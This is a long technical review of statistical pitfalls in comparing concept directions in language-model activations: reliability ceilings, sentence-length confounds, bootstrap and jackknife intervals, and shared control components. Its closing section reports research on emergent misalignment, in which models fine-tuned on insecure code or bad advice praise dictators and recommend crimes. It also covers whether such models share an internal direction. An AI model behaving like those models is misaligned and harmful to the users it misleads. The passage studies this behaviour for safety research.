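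After Spearman–Brown correction, the estimated reliability of a direction computed from all fifteen topics is 0.85 to 0.93 for English, 0.74 to 0.86 for Hausa and 0.18 to 0.57 for Yoruba. The Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B has the lowest reliability, with a noise ratio of about 4.5. Sampling error makes up 82% of its expected squared length, so steering with it would add mostly noise.

The models also split Yoruba into more tokens per word (2.6 to 2.9, compared with 1.1 for English and 1.8 to 2.0 for Hausa). This could make a direction harder to estimate, but so could having less Yoruba in the training data. Three languages are too few to separate these two effects, and Said and colleagues make no causal claim.

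### Accurate probes and unstable directions

The researchers trained the probes on the 40 pairs from the selection topics and tested them on the 60 pairs from the other topics. Accuracy stayed above chance at all 23 layers that the study selected for agreement, counting both final-token and mean-pooled activations. In Gemma 4 E2B, a probe classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly at a layer where the cosine between two versions of the sentiment direction was only 0.101.

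The error model helps explain how both can happen. By the same steps as before, a full-sample estimate has an expected cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+q}$ with the true direction, which equals the square root of the estimate's reliability. This Yoruba direction has a reliability of about 0.18, so its expected cosine with the true direction is about 0.43. Two estimates can each have a cosine of 0.43 with the true direction but only 0.18 with each other, because their errors point in unrelated directions. Such an estimate can still sort messages better than chance.

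Said and colleagues suggest instead that different topics contain different cues to sentiment, any of which can support a classifier, but they did not test this explanation. The probes' weights were even less stable than the mean-difference vectors, with lower split-half agreement in all 23 cases (for example, 0.516 against 0.858 for English in Gemma 4 E2B). However, the study used layers chosen to suit mean-difference vectors and one fixed setting for the probes.

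Reliability therefore needs a separate check, even when classification is good. For example, the classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues used to choose layers could not show whether a second sample of questions would produce a similar hint vector.

### A reproducible direction for sentence length

Any confound appears in both halves of the data and so counts as signal in the reliability formula. High agreement between the halves therefore does not show that a direction represents sentiment.

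To check whether sentence length explained the agreement, the researchers averaged the two activations within each pair, then subtracted the average for shorter pairs from the average for longer ones. They measured overlap as the absolute cosine between this length direction and the sentiment direction. For Yoruba in AfroLlama with mean pooling, the two halves agreed most at layer 2, where their cosine was 0.943, higher than any value in the table for native texts. The overlap with length at that layer was 0.997, so the "sentiment" direction was almost identical to the length direction.

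Mean pooling may be the cause. In many language models, the first token has a far larger activation than the others, and averaging over a longer message shrinks its contribution. A small difference in average length between pleased and annoyed messages could therefore dominate the mean-difference vector.

Said and colleagues allowed only layers with a length overlap below 0.15, and no layer qualified in this case. With a limit of 0.20, one layer qualified, and its agreement on the fifteen topics was 0.385. Of the 24 combinations of model, language and averaging method, 16 kept the same layer for every limit from 0.10 to 0.25. The limit addresses only length, so another difference, such as more negations in annoyed messages, would pass the check and raise the agreement.

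### A ceiling for translated messages

The study had three other versions of the Hausa and Yoruba texts: human translations of the English messages, machine translations of the same messages, and native messages machine-translated into English and back. The researchers compared the sentiment direction from each version with the direction from the native texts, using the same layer and the same fifteen topics.

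For human translations into Hausa, the final-token directions in Gemma 4 E2B had a cosine of 0.464. Split halves agreed at 0.703 for native texts but at only 0.332 for the translations. The Spearman–Brown correction gives

$$R_{\text{native}} = \frac{2 \times 0.703}{1 + 0.703} = 0.826, \qquad R_{\text{translated}} = \frac{2 \times 0.332}{1 + 0.332} = 0.498$$

The ceiling is therefore √(0.826 × 0.498) = 0.641, and the disattenuated cosine is 0.464/0.641 = 0.72. This correction lowers the estimated angle between the two directions from 62 degrees to 44. Sampling error could account for about two thirds of the gap between 0.464 and 1.

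It could even account for all of it. The 95% interval for the difference between the ceiling and the observed cosine, obtained by leaving out one topic at a time, runs from -0.35 to 0.70, which includes zero. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether translation changed the sentiment direction.

Correcting for the ceiling can also change which version looks closest to native writing. For the same model, language and token position, machine translations had a higher raw cosine with native texts than human translations did (0.524 against 0.464). But the direction from machine translations was also more reliable, with a ceiling of 0.772, and after correction human translations have the higher cosine (0.72 against 0.68). The intervals are too wide for either order to be secure, but ranking the translations by their raw cosines would still be a mistake. In 14 of 15 combinations, human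 translations had the lowest split-half agreement of the four versions, so attenuation usually lowered their cosines the most.

### Fifteen cosines above their ceilings

Texts translated into English and back gave cosines above the ceiling in all fifteen combinations. These four cover much of the range:

| Model, language and method | Observed cosine | Ceiling | Disattenuated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
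| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa, final token | 0.785 | 0.744 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Hausa, final token | 0.889 | 0.814 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Yoruba, final token | 0.675 | 0.504 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba, final token | 0.517 | 0.290 | 1.78 |

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so values of 1.06 and 1.78 are impossible. The interval for the difference includes zero in six of the fifteen cases, so chance might explain some of them, but it is unlikely to explain why all fifteen differences fall on the same side of zero.

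The likely culprit is the assumption of independent errors. A message translated into English and back still has the topic, the events and much of the phrasing of the original. If the native sample happens to contain unusually blunt complaints, so does the back-translated one, and the term $e_1 \cdot e_2$ no longer averages to zero. Let $\rho$ be its expected value divided by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\lVert e_1 \rVert^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert e_2 \rVert^2]}$, which works like a correlation between the errors and lies between -1 and 1. The formula becomes

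$$\cos(\hat u, \hat v) \approx \frac{\cos(u,v) + \rho\sqrt{q_1 q_2}}{\sqrt{(1+q_1)(1+q_2)}}$$

In the extreme case of an exact copy, the cosine is always 1, however noisy the vector is, while the ceiling remains $1/(1+q)$.

In Gemma 4 E2B, the Hausa directions had noise ratios of 0.21 for native texts and 0.25 for back-translated ones. The observed cosine of 0.889 would require $\rho$ to be about 0.4 even if the true directions were identical. If $\rho$ were 1, its maximum, the true cosine would be 0.86. So if the error model is right, the true cosine is between 0.86 and 1. This is high, but less impressive given that the texts are two versions of the same sentences.

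Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1910, when Brown objected that the errors in two tests might be correlated. Spearman answered that the investigator should then design a better experiment. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives how a correlation changes when the two variables share part of their error. *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* (2014) points out that the Spearman–Brown formula and the correction for attenuation both depend on uncorrelated errors. Said and colleagues accordingly call their ceiling a reference score and warn against treating it as a strict upper bound.

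The human and machine translations also have the same topics as the native texts, although their sentences do not come from the native ones. The shared topics could have raised their cosines too, which would make the disattenuated value of 0.72 too high. Errors can also be dependent for other reasons, such as a control set shared by both vectors.

Spearman's advice is easy to follow here, because the data already come in halves. A researcher can compute the native direction from half A of the topics and the translated direction from half B, so that no topic contributes to both. Each vector then uses only half the data, which means that the ceiling needs no Spearman–Brown correction:

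$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat u_A, \hat v_B)}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable. The same design also works for comparing a prompt with a steering vector, with the steering vector computed from one half of the questions and the prompt-induced shift from the other half.

The formula works well when the errors are independent. Ji's correction has this form, with a fresh set of noise draws for every gradient, and it passed two checks. After correction, the gap for the smallest images barely depended on the number of draws. When Ji extrapolated to unlimited draws, the cosine between two estimates of the same full-size gradient was 1.005 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.016), and the theoretical value is 1.

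Whether topic effects count as error depends on the research question. If the question is whether back-translation preserves the sentiment direction for these fifteen topics, both vectors should capture the topic effects, so a ceiling based on splitting the topics is too low. If the question is about sentiment in general, the topic effects are error, and the observed cosine is too high.

### Ceilings built on weak signals

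Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts brain activity, because a brain responds a little differently each time to the same stimulus. They call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for four common ways of estimating it and compares them with simulations and brain recordings. One method splits repeated trials into halves, applies the Spearman–Brown correction and takes the square root. A single square root is enough because only the recording is noisy, not the prediction.

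This method overestimates the ceiling when the signal is weak and the recording is short. Agreement between the halves then fluctuates around a small value and is sometimes negative. Researchers set negative values to zero because they have no real square root, but keep the values that are too high by chance. The estimate is too low when the response itself varies between trials, for instance because each trial comes from a different person, but this error shrinks as the number of trials grows. Noise shared by several trials raises the estimate because the method counts that noise as signal.

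Said and colleagues left the ceiling undefined when agreement between the two halves was negative. This happened with human translations into Yoruba in Gemma 4 E4B with mean pooling, where the halves had an average cosine of -0.053. Excluding such cases avoids making up a value, but it doesn't remove the bias, because cases that are positive by chance stay in.

For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from the variation between trials instead of from split halves. For a mean-difference vector $\bar d$ computed from $n$ independent pairs, the equivalent is

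$$R \approx 1 - \frac{s^2/n}{\lVert \bar d \rVert^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the sum of the squared distances between the pair differences and $\bar d$, divided by $n-1$. If pairs come in groups by topic, the topic averages take the place of the pairs. This needs no random splits, but it can also turn out negative when the signal is weak.

Low reliability makes the corrected cosine unstable as well. In a simulation reported in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The comparisons between native texts and human translations in Gemma 4 E2B give a sense of the same problem:

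| Language and method | Split-half cosines | Ceiling | Observed cosine | Disattenuated cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, final token | 0.703 and 0.332 | 0.641 | 0.464 | 0.72 |
| Yoruba, final token | 0.101 and 0.019 | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| Yoruba, mean pooling | 0.317 and 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.143 | 1.57 |

The disattenuated cosines for Hausa and Yoruba are almost the same, but only the Hausa value has much evidence to support it. The Yoruba value comes from dividing one number close to zero by another, and switching to mean pooling more than doubles it.

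When only a lower bound on the noise ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected score, capped at 1. In the table, the intervals would be 0.46 to 0.72 for Hausa, 0.06 to 0.71 for Yoruba at the final token, and 0.14 to 1 for Yoruba with mean pooling. The Yoruba intervals are so wide that little can be concluded from them. None of the intervals include the sampling uncertainty in their endpoints, and if the errors are positively correlated, even the raw cosine may be too high. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) offers a conservative way to quantify the uncertainty of a corrected correlation in small samples.

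An unreliable direction needs more data, because a correction cannot recover information that the data do not contain. The noise ratio is inversely proportional to the number of topics. Raising the reliability of the Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B from 0.18 to 0.9 would mean reducing the noise ratio from about 4.5 to 0.11, which would take about 40 times as many topics, or 600 instead of 15. This estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for the split-half cosine behind it runs from -0.10 to 0.30. At the upper end, about ten times as many topics would do, but if the true value is zero or below, no number of topics would be enough.

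## Sample size and confidence intervals in studies of concept directions

How much data is needed to estimate a concept direction depends on how quickly its sampling error shrinks as examples are added. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this for vectors that separate a model's activations for examples of a concept, such as striped pictures, from those for random examples. Some methods train a classifier to find such a vector, while the simplest subtracts one group's average activation from the other's to get a mean-difference vector.

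### Error and the number of examples

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of random examples, $N$, from 10 to 300, in models that process images, text, tables, or images with text. At each $N$ they computed 50 vectors, each from a new draw of random examples, and added up the variances of all the coordinates. They did this ten times. For mean-difference vectors they also prove that

$$\operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{Cov}(\hat v)) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

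where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the activations for random examples. The left-hand side is the expected squared length of the error. An average over $N$ independent examples has $1/N$ of the variance of a single example, and the average over the concept examples adds no variance because the theorem treats those examples as fixed.

The experiments agreed closely. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the total variance in BERT, a language model. The constant $b$ was practically zero for mean-difference vectors and about 0.1 for a logistic regression classifier.

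Keeping the concept examples fixed makes sense when they are scarce, and a typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50. But a different sample of 50 would have a different average. If both kinds of example have the same total variance $s^2$, the full squared error with $n$ concept examples and $N$ random examples is $s^2(1/n + 1/N)$. With 50 concept examples, raising $N$ from 50 to 300 cuts the error from $0.040s^2$ to $0.023s^2$, and even unlimited random examples cannot bring it below $0.020s^2$. So two vectors that share their concept examples can agree almost perfectly even if new concept examples would give a different direction. In a separate experiment, using more concept examples also made the vectors more stable.

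### Reliability at different sample sizes

These experiments measured variance, and a cosine also depends on how long the true difference is. For paired data, let $s^2$ be the variance of the pair differences, added up over all coordinates. With $n$ pairs, the expected squared error is $s^2/n$, so the noise ratio and the expected cosine between two independent estimates are

$$q = \frac{s^2}{n\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1+q} = \frac{n}{n + s^2/\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

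Suppose the squared length of the true difference is 2% of $s^2$. Then $R = n/(n+50)$:

| Pairs | Noise ratio $q$ | Split-half reliability | Expected cosine between full-sample vectors, $R$ | Observed cosine if the true cosine is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

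The last column assumes that both vectors come from the same number of pairs and have independent errors. The 2% is invented, and a real study would have to estimate its own value, for example from split halves.

The table shows why cosines from different studies are hard to compare. A true cosine of 0.8 with 100 pairs per vector should give an observed cosine of about 0.53, and so should a true cosine of 0.6 with 400 pairs per vector. The same problem can arise within a study. Nguyen and colleagues built each hint vector from between 41 and 201 responses that mentioned the cue, so some of their cosines probably had much lower ceilings than others.

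Comparing layers is no safer, even though the texts are the same at every layer. Wenkmann and Garreau tested two layers of BERT and found that the fitted variance of the mean-difference vectors was 35% higher at the later one. The length of the true difference can also change with depth. If the cosine between a prompt-induced shift and a steering vector peaks at layer 15, the two directions may be most similar there, or the noise ratio may be lowest.

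Braun chose 250 pairs per steering vector based on experiments on how quickly the vectors converged. Such checks can mislead if they compare a vector from part of the data with the vector from all of it, because the two share pairs. Even if the true mean activation difference were zero, a vector from 250 of 500 pairs would have an expected cosine of about $\sqrt{250/500}$, or 0.71, with the vector from all 500.

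### Why bootstrapped cosines come out too low

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured a cosine. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, computed such intervals for directions of emotional meaning in English, Polish and French. They started from lists of words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how exciting) and, in English and Polish, dominance (how much in control they make one feel). In each language, they found the directions in word-vector space along which these ratings rise. The three languages share one vector space, so the researchers could compute cosines between directions from different languages. Sampling error lowers these cosines in much the same way as it lowers cosines between mean-difference vectors from a language model.

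The researchers computed the intervals with the bootstrap. They drew $n$ words at random with replacement from a list of $n$ words and their ratings, so some words came up several times and others not at all. They did this for both languages, fitted both directions again and recomputed the cosine. The spread of the cosine over many repetitions estimates how much it would vary if they collected new data.

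The average of the resampled cosines is a different matter, because it lies below the observed cosine. To see why, take a mean-difference vector $\bar d = v + e$ from $n$ pairs. The bootstrap treats these $n$ pairs as the whole population, so a resampled vector scatters around $\bar d$, which already contains an error:

$$\bar d^* = \bar d + e^* = v + e + e^*$$

The new error $e^*$ also comes from averaging $n$ pairs with about the same spread, so it has about the same expected squared length as $e$. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add:

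$$\mathbb{E}[\lVert \bar d^* \rVert^2] \approx \lVert v \rVert^2 (1 + 2q)$$

As with ordinary attenuation, the errors average out of the inner product but lengthen the vectors. If two vectors have a true cosine of $c$ and the same noise ratio,

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \frac{c}{1+q}, \qquad \text{average resampled cosine} \approx \frac{c}{1+2q}$$

With $c$ = 0.8 and $q$ = 0.5, the observed cosine is about 0.53 and the resampled cosines average about 0.40. The interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled cosines would lie around 0.40, further from the true value than the observed cosine is. The usual bias correction adds the gap between 0.53 and 0.40 to the observed cosine, which gives 0.67. This is closer but still too low.

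Comparing resampled vectors with each other causes the opposite problem. Two bootstrap versions of the same vector share the error $e$, so their expected cosine is $(1+q)/(1+2q)$. For $q$ = 0.5 that is 0.75, although two independent estimates would have a cosine of only 0.67. As $q$ grows, the bootstrap cosine approaches 0.5 instead of zero, so a direction made of pure noise can look moderately stable.

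### An interval around the observed cosine

Sikora and colleagues knew that resampling lowers the cosine, so they took only the spread from the bootstrap and kept the interval around the observed value. They measured the spread after the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near -1 and 1:

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If $\hat\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the transformed resampled cosines and $z$ is the transformed observed cosine, the two ends of the 95% interval are

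$$\tanh(z \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma_z)$$

Converting the interval back with tanh keeps both endpoints between -1 and 1. With $\hat\sigma_z$ = 0.08, an observed cosine of 0.95 has an interval from 0.93 to 0.96.

This hybrid interval avoids adding noise a second time but does not remove the effect of the original noise. In the example above, the observed cosine is 0.53. If $\hat\sigma_z$ is again 0.08, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.64, which excludes the true cosine of 0.8. The interval describes the cosine that a study of the same size would observe, which can be far from the cosine between the true directions.

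The problem could be serious in this study, because the word lists differ greatly in size. The analysis used 13,541 English words, 3,584 Polish words and 993 French words. The cosines for valence were lower when French was involved, which might suggest that French speakers organise pleasantness differently. But suppose that the true direction is the same in all three languages, and that the noise ratio is inversely proportional to the number of words and equals 1 at 700 words. Sampling error alone would then give the values in the last column:

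| Languages | 95% interval for valence | Middle of the interval on the Fisher scale | Expected cosine if the directions are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The close fit is weak evidence, because 700 was chosen to produce it and the noise per word may differ across languages. Arousal fits less well. Its cosine was about 0.70 between Polish and French and 0.69 between English and French, but if sample size alone explained the differences, the Polish-French cosine would be clearly lower than the English-French one. Still, the confidence intervals for valence are consistent with the languages sharing one direction.

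The study handles this better in a test that pools the words of two languages, shuffles the language labels while keeping the group sizes, and fits both directions again. A shuffled group of 993 words has roughly as much sampling error as the real French list, so the baseline falls when the reliability does. Sikora and colleagues acknowledge that a low cosine in this test could also come from lists that contain different kinds of words.

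### Cosines close to 1

Attenuation shrinks the cosine proportionally, so the absolute error is largest when two directions are nearly the same. *Cosine metric as a structural economic similarity measure* (Telezhkina and Wied, 2026) shows this in simulations with vectors of three regression coefficients, which describe how wages depend on education and experience. With 50 observations, the average estimate was 0.021 too low for a true cosine of 0.5, 0.039 too low for 0.9 and 0.043 too low for 0.99. All three errors are about 4% of the true cosine. For a true cosine of zero there was almost no bias. With 200 observations the loss fell to about 1%, as expected if the noise ratio falls as $1/n$. Losses in thousands of dimensions can be far larger, as in the earlier table, where the cosine estimated from 100 pairs was a third too low.

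The coverage of confidence intervals can also differ from its nominal level when the true cosine is near 1. Telezhkina and Wied use the delta method, which approximates the error in the cosine by a linear function of the errors in the two vectors. This works well when the vectors are 60 degrees apart, where turning one vector 5 degrees further away lowers the cosine from 0.50 to 0.42 and turning it 5 degrees closer raises it to 0.57. When the vectors line up, turning one by 5 degrees in any direction lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.996. The linear part of the error is zero there, and the remaining part can only lower the cosine. For a true cosine of 0.99, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 99.1% of the time with 50 observations and 93.3% of the time with 500.

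Telezhkina and Wied recommend checking whether two directions are identical by testing whether one vector is a multiple of the other. They compared New Jersey after its 1992 minimum-wage rise with a weighted mix of other states. The cosine was 0.996, with an interval from 0.986 to 1.000, and the test found no detectable difference (p = 0.17). The test requires inverting the covariance matrix of the errors. This is manageable with three coefficients, but a few hundred pairs are too few to give an invertible estimate for 4,096 coordinates. Researchers who study activations can instead compare the cosine with its reliability ceiling, or shuffle the labels of two pooled data sets, as Sikora and colleagues did.

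### Leaving out one topic at a time

A natural way to fix the hybrid interval is to recompute the reliability ceiling in every bootstrap sample and divide by it. This fails with ordinary split halves, because copies of the same pair can end up in both halves and raise their agreement. The jackknife avoids duplicates by only removing data. Said and colleagues used it for their sentiment directions, removing one of the 15 evaluation topics at a time, with all four of its pairs, and recalculating the cosine. If $T_{(-j)}$ is the result without topic $j$ and $\bar T$ is the average of these $m$ = 15 results, the standard error is

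$$\widehat{\text{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(T_{(-j)} - \bar T\right)^2}$$

The factor in front is much larger than in the usual formula for the standard error of an average because any two of the 15 results share most of their data, so they differ very little. For a simple average, removing item $j$ changes the result by only $1/(m-1)$ of that item's distance from the average, and the factor exactly corrects for this. The 95% interval is the original result plus or minus 2.14 standard errors, where 2.14 comes from Student's t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom.

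For native Hausa texts and human translations in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine at the final token was 0.464, with an interval from -0.042 to 0.970, which is compatible with almost anything from unrelated directions to nearly identical ones. Mean pooling gave almost the same cosine, 0.476, but a much narrower interval, from 0.319 to 0.634, so reporting only the cosines would make the two results look equally reliable.

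The wide interval corresponds to a standard error of 0.236. Removing a topic would change the cosine by about 0.25 if that topic alone were responsible, or by about 0.06 if all 15 topics contributed equally. Publishing the cosine after each of the 15 removals would show which case is closer to the truth and whether any unusual topic should be examined further.

Said and colleagues checked the method on synthetic data in seven scenarios, with 16 to 1,536 dimensions, weak and strong signals, and several kinds of noise. The intervals contained the target value 93.3% to 99.7% of the time. With 300 data sets per scenario, the shortfall from the intended 95% to 93.3% could be chance, and 99.7% means that some intervals were wider than necessary. This coverage is reassuring about sampling variation, but the intervals describe results at the study's own sample size and, like the hybrid interval,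 do not correct for attenuation. The simulations did not validate the intervals for the ceiling.

### Resampling topics and speakers

Removing or resampling single pairs would make the intervals too narrow, because pairs on the same topic share accidental features. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between topics and $\omega^2$ the variance between pairs on the same topic. With $m$ topics and $k$ pairs per topic, the squared error is

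$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\omega^2}{mk}$$

If topics vary with variance $\tau^2$ and pairs within a topic vary with variance $\omega^2$, the mean over $m$ topics with $k$ pairs each has variance $\tau^2/m + \omega^2/(mk)$. Resampling pairs as if they were independent would estimate this variance as roughly $(\tau^2 + \omega^2)/(mk)$. With 15 topics, four pairs each and equal variances, the correct value is $0.083\tau^2$ and the estimate is $0.033\tau^2$, so the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.6. Writing more messages about the same 15 topics would shrink only the $\omega^2/(mk)$ term.

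*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* is an extreme case, with 800 recordings per emotion but only ten speakers. The directions for anger from two groups of five speakers had a cosine of just 0.65, which implies a noise ratio of 0.54 for five speakers, much more than the number of recordings would suggest. If differences between speakers cause all of that noise, more recordings of the same ten people would hardly help, and raising the cosine between two independent estimates to 0.95 would take about 50 speakers for each.

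Shared speakers can also raise a cosine. In the study, cosines between emotion directions were higher when both directions came from the same ten speakers than when they came from separate groups. By the study's estimate, speaker identity accounted for roughly a third of the apparent similarity. Researchers therefore have to keep all the data from each speaker or topic together, both when they resample and when they divide the data between two vectors.

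### Sources of variation outside the interval

A confidence interval reflects variation only from the steps that the resampling repeats. Said and colleagues kept the selected layer fixed when they resampled. For native Hausa texts in Gemma 4 E2B, the two halves agreed at 0.703 at the final token, with an interval from 0.606 to 0.800. Across their 20 allocations of topics, each with its own selected layer, agreement ranged from 0.309 to the published 0.703, with a median of 0.563. This range shows how much a result can change when a study repeats its earlier steps, though it is not a confidence interval.

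Prompt wording raises the same issue in comparisons with steering vectors. "Be honest." and "Answer truthfully." may shift the activations in somewhat different directions. If a researcher runs 500 questions with only the first prompt, resampling the questions gives an interval for that wording only. To get an interval for honesty prompts in general, the researcher would need to use several wordings and resample the wordings, keeping each one's questions together, as with topics.

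A confidence interval that applies to new authors is harder to estimate. Said and colleagues had only three writers per language, so leaving out one author at a time would give only three results, even with complete records of who wrote what. The multiplier for the standard error would rise from 2.14 to 4.30, and the standard error itself would be very uncertain.

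## Shared components in misalignment and clinical-cost directions

More data reduces sampling error but cannot remove a component that two vectors share, such as the effect of reading any instruction. A shared component can give the vectors a high cosine even when their concepts are unrelated. This complicates recent work on models that misbehave broadly after narrow training and on how models weigh the consequences of medical errors.

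### How a common part raises the cosine

Write two difference vectors as $u = c + s_1$ and $v = c + s_2$, where $c$ is the shared component and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are specific to each concept. Suppose that all three parts are at right angles and that the specific parts have the same length, $\lVert s \rVert$. The inner product $u \cdot v$ is then $\lVert c \rVert^2$, and each vector has a squared length of $\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2$, so

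$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2}$$

If two vectors of equal length have a shared part, and their remaining parts are at right angles to it and to each other, their cosine equals the shared part's fraction of each vector's squared length. Suppose "Be honest." shifts a model by (6, 3, 0) and "Be polite." shifts it by (6, 0, 3), because any instruction changes the first number. The cosine is 36/45, or 0.8, even though the parts specific to honesty and politeness are at right angles and the shared part is only twice as long as each of them.

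The formula has the same form as the one for reliability, $1/(1+q)$, with $\lVert s \rVert^2 / \lVert c \rVert^2$ in place of the noise ratio $q$. A larger sample reduces $q$ but not this ratio, so the cosine between the honesty and politeness shifts would stay at 0.8.

A shared component can also make a cosine strongly negative. Reversing the shared part of one of the two vectors, as in (-6, 0, 3), would change the cosine to -0.8.

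### Two differences with one control sample

Even pure chance can create a shared component if two difference vectors subtract the same control runs. Suppose a researcher compares two prompts with one set of unprompted runs, and neither prompt has any effect. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sampling errors in the two prompted averages and $k$ the error in the control average, all independent and with the same expected squared length $L$. The difference vectors are $u = a - k$ and $v = b - k$. Of the four products in $u \cdot v$, only $k \cdot k$ has a nonzero expected value:

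$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = \mathbb{E}[\lVert k \rVert^2] = L, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\lVert u \rVert^2] = \mathbb{E}[\lVert v \rVert^2] = 2L, \qquad \cos(u,v) \approx \frac{L}{2L} = 0.5$$

In the invented honesty example, one vector added the shared runs and the other subtracted them, which is why the same arithmetic gave -0.5.

With $n_p$ runs for each prompt and $n_k$ control runs, the expected cosine is $n_p/(n_p + n_k)$. A control sample four times as large as each prompted sample lowers it to 0.2, and one a quarter as large raises it to 0.8. Medical statisticians face the same effect when several treatments share one control group, because if the control patients do unusually well by chance, every treatment looks worse. *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (2023) gives an example with 1,200 patients, five treatments and one control group, in which the estimated effects of any two treatments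 have a correlation of about 0.5.

The bias is smaller when the prompts have real effects. If two true differences are orthogonal, each has noise ratio $q$, and their estimates share an equally large control sample, the expected cosine between the estimates is $0.5q/(1+q)$. This is 0.25 for $q = 1$ and about 0.05 for $q = 0.1$, so the bias matters most for weak prompts and small samples.

Separate control samples remove the effect completely, because the two vectors then share no error. However, each control sample is smaller, and the extra noise lowers the cosine. *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (Huang, 2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback using data from Tahoe-100M, an experiment that treated about 50 cancer cell lines together in each well of a laboratory plate. Huang used the average response of the other lines to predict how a drug changed one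 line's gene activity, taking that average either from the same well or from a second well with the same drug and dose.

Predictions from the same well had a 0.23 advantage in correlation with the true response when the same untreated well was subtracted for every response. When one untreated well was subtracted for the predicted line and another for the other lines, the advantage fell to 0.08. The shared control therefore contributed 0.15, but noise in the single control wells also compressed the remaining advantage. With references that shared no control well, such as the average of about 90 other treated wells, the advantage was 0.19 to 0.22. Splitting a large control set in two is therefore much better than using two tiny sets.

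Huang also found a shared component where no drug acted. Each plate had two untreated wells, and the difference between them in one cell line had a median correlation of 0.70 with the average difference in the other lines. All the lines in a well go through the same handling, so they change together. Random halves of a well's cells also share that handling. About a third of what two halves had in common did not recur in a second well, so a reliability ceiling based on such halves would be too high.

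A larger control sample does not correct a systematic difference between the control and every treated condition. *Diversity by Design* (2025), a study of models that predict the effects of altering genes, calls this difference control bias. When it is much larger than the differences between treatments, all treatments look alike, and their average seems to predict each one well. In simulations, this average scored better as the control bias grew. The study recommends choosing a better reference. In a prompt study, this could be a neutral instruction of the same length.

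*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* subtracts the same neutral recordings from all its emotion directions. The comparison across separate speakers, which gave the estimate that speaker identity accounts for about a third of the similarity, therefore also separated the neutral recordings. It also used five speakers per direction instead of ten. Given the noise ratio of 0.54 implied by the results for anger, halving the number of speakers could alone lower a cosine by about 18%. Speaker identity may therefore account for less than a third of the similarity.

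### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, can change the model's behavior far beyond the subject of the new training data. Models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code have praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, can also cause it.

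In 2025, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined whether different training data cause the same internal change. They computed a mean-difference vector for misalignment in each of several fine-tuned models and found that the cosines between these vectors were mostly above 0.8. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.8 would mean that 80% of each vector's squared length is shared. The shared part could be misalignment or something else the models have in common.

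Some evidence suggests that the shared component represents misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) reports that removing one model's direction from models trained with other data and methods eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers. It also notes that all the models in the 2025 study started from one released checkpoint, so their agreement does not show that different base models would converge. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds its direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses and warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style. If misaligned answers tend to be blunter than aligned ones in every model, all the vectors will share a component for bluntness.

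In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenged the claim of a common direction. They noticed that the data sets behind the high cosines all had the format of people asking for advice. To test whether this mattered, they rewrote some data as programming tasks with the same content. For instance, the question "What kind of music do you like?" became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. They then compared misalignment directions between fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

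| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 | -0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
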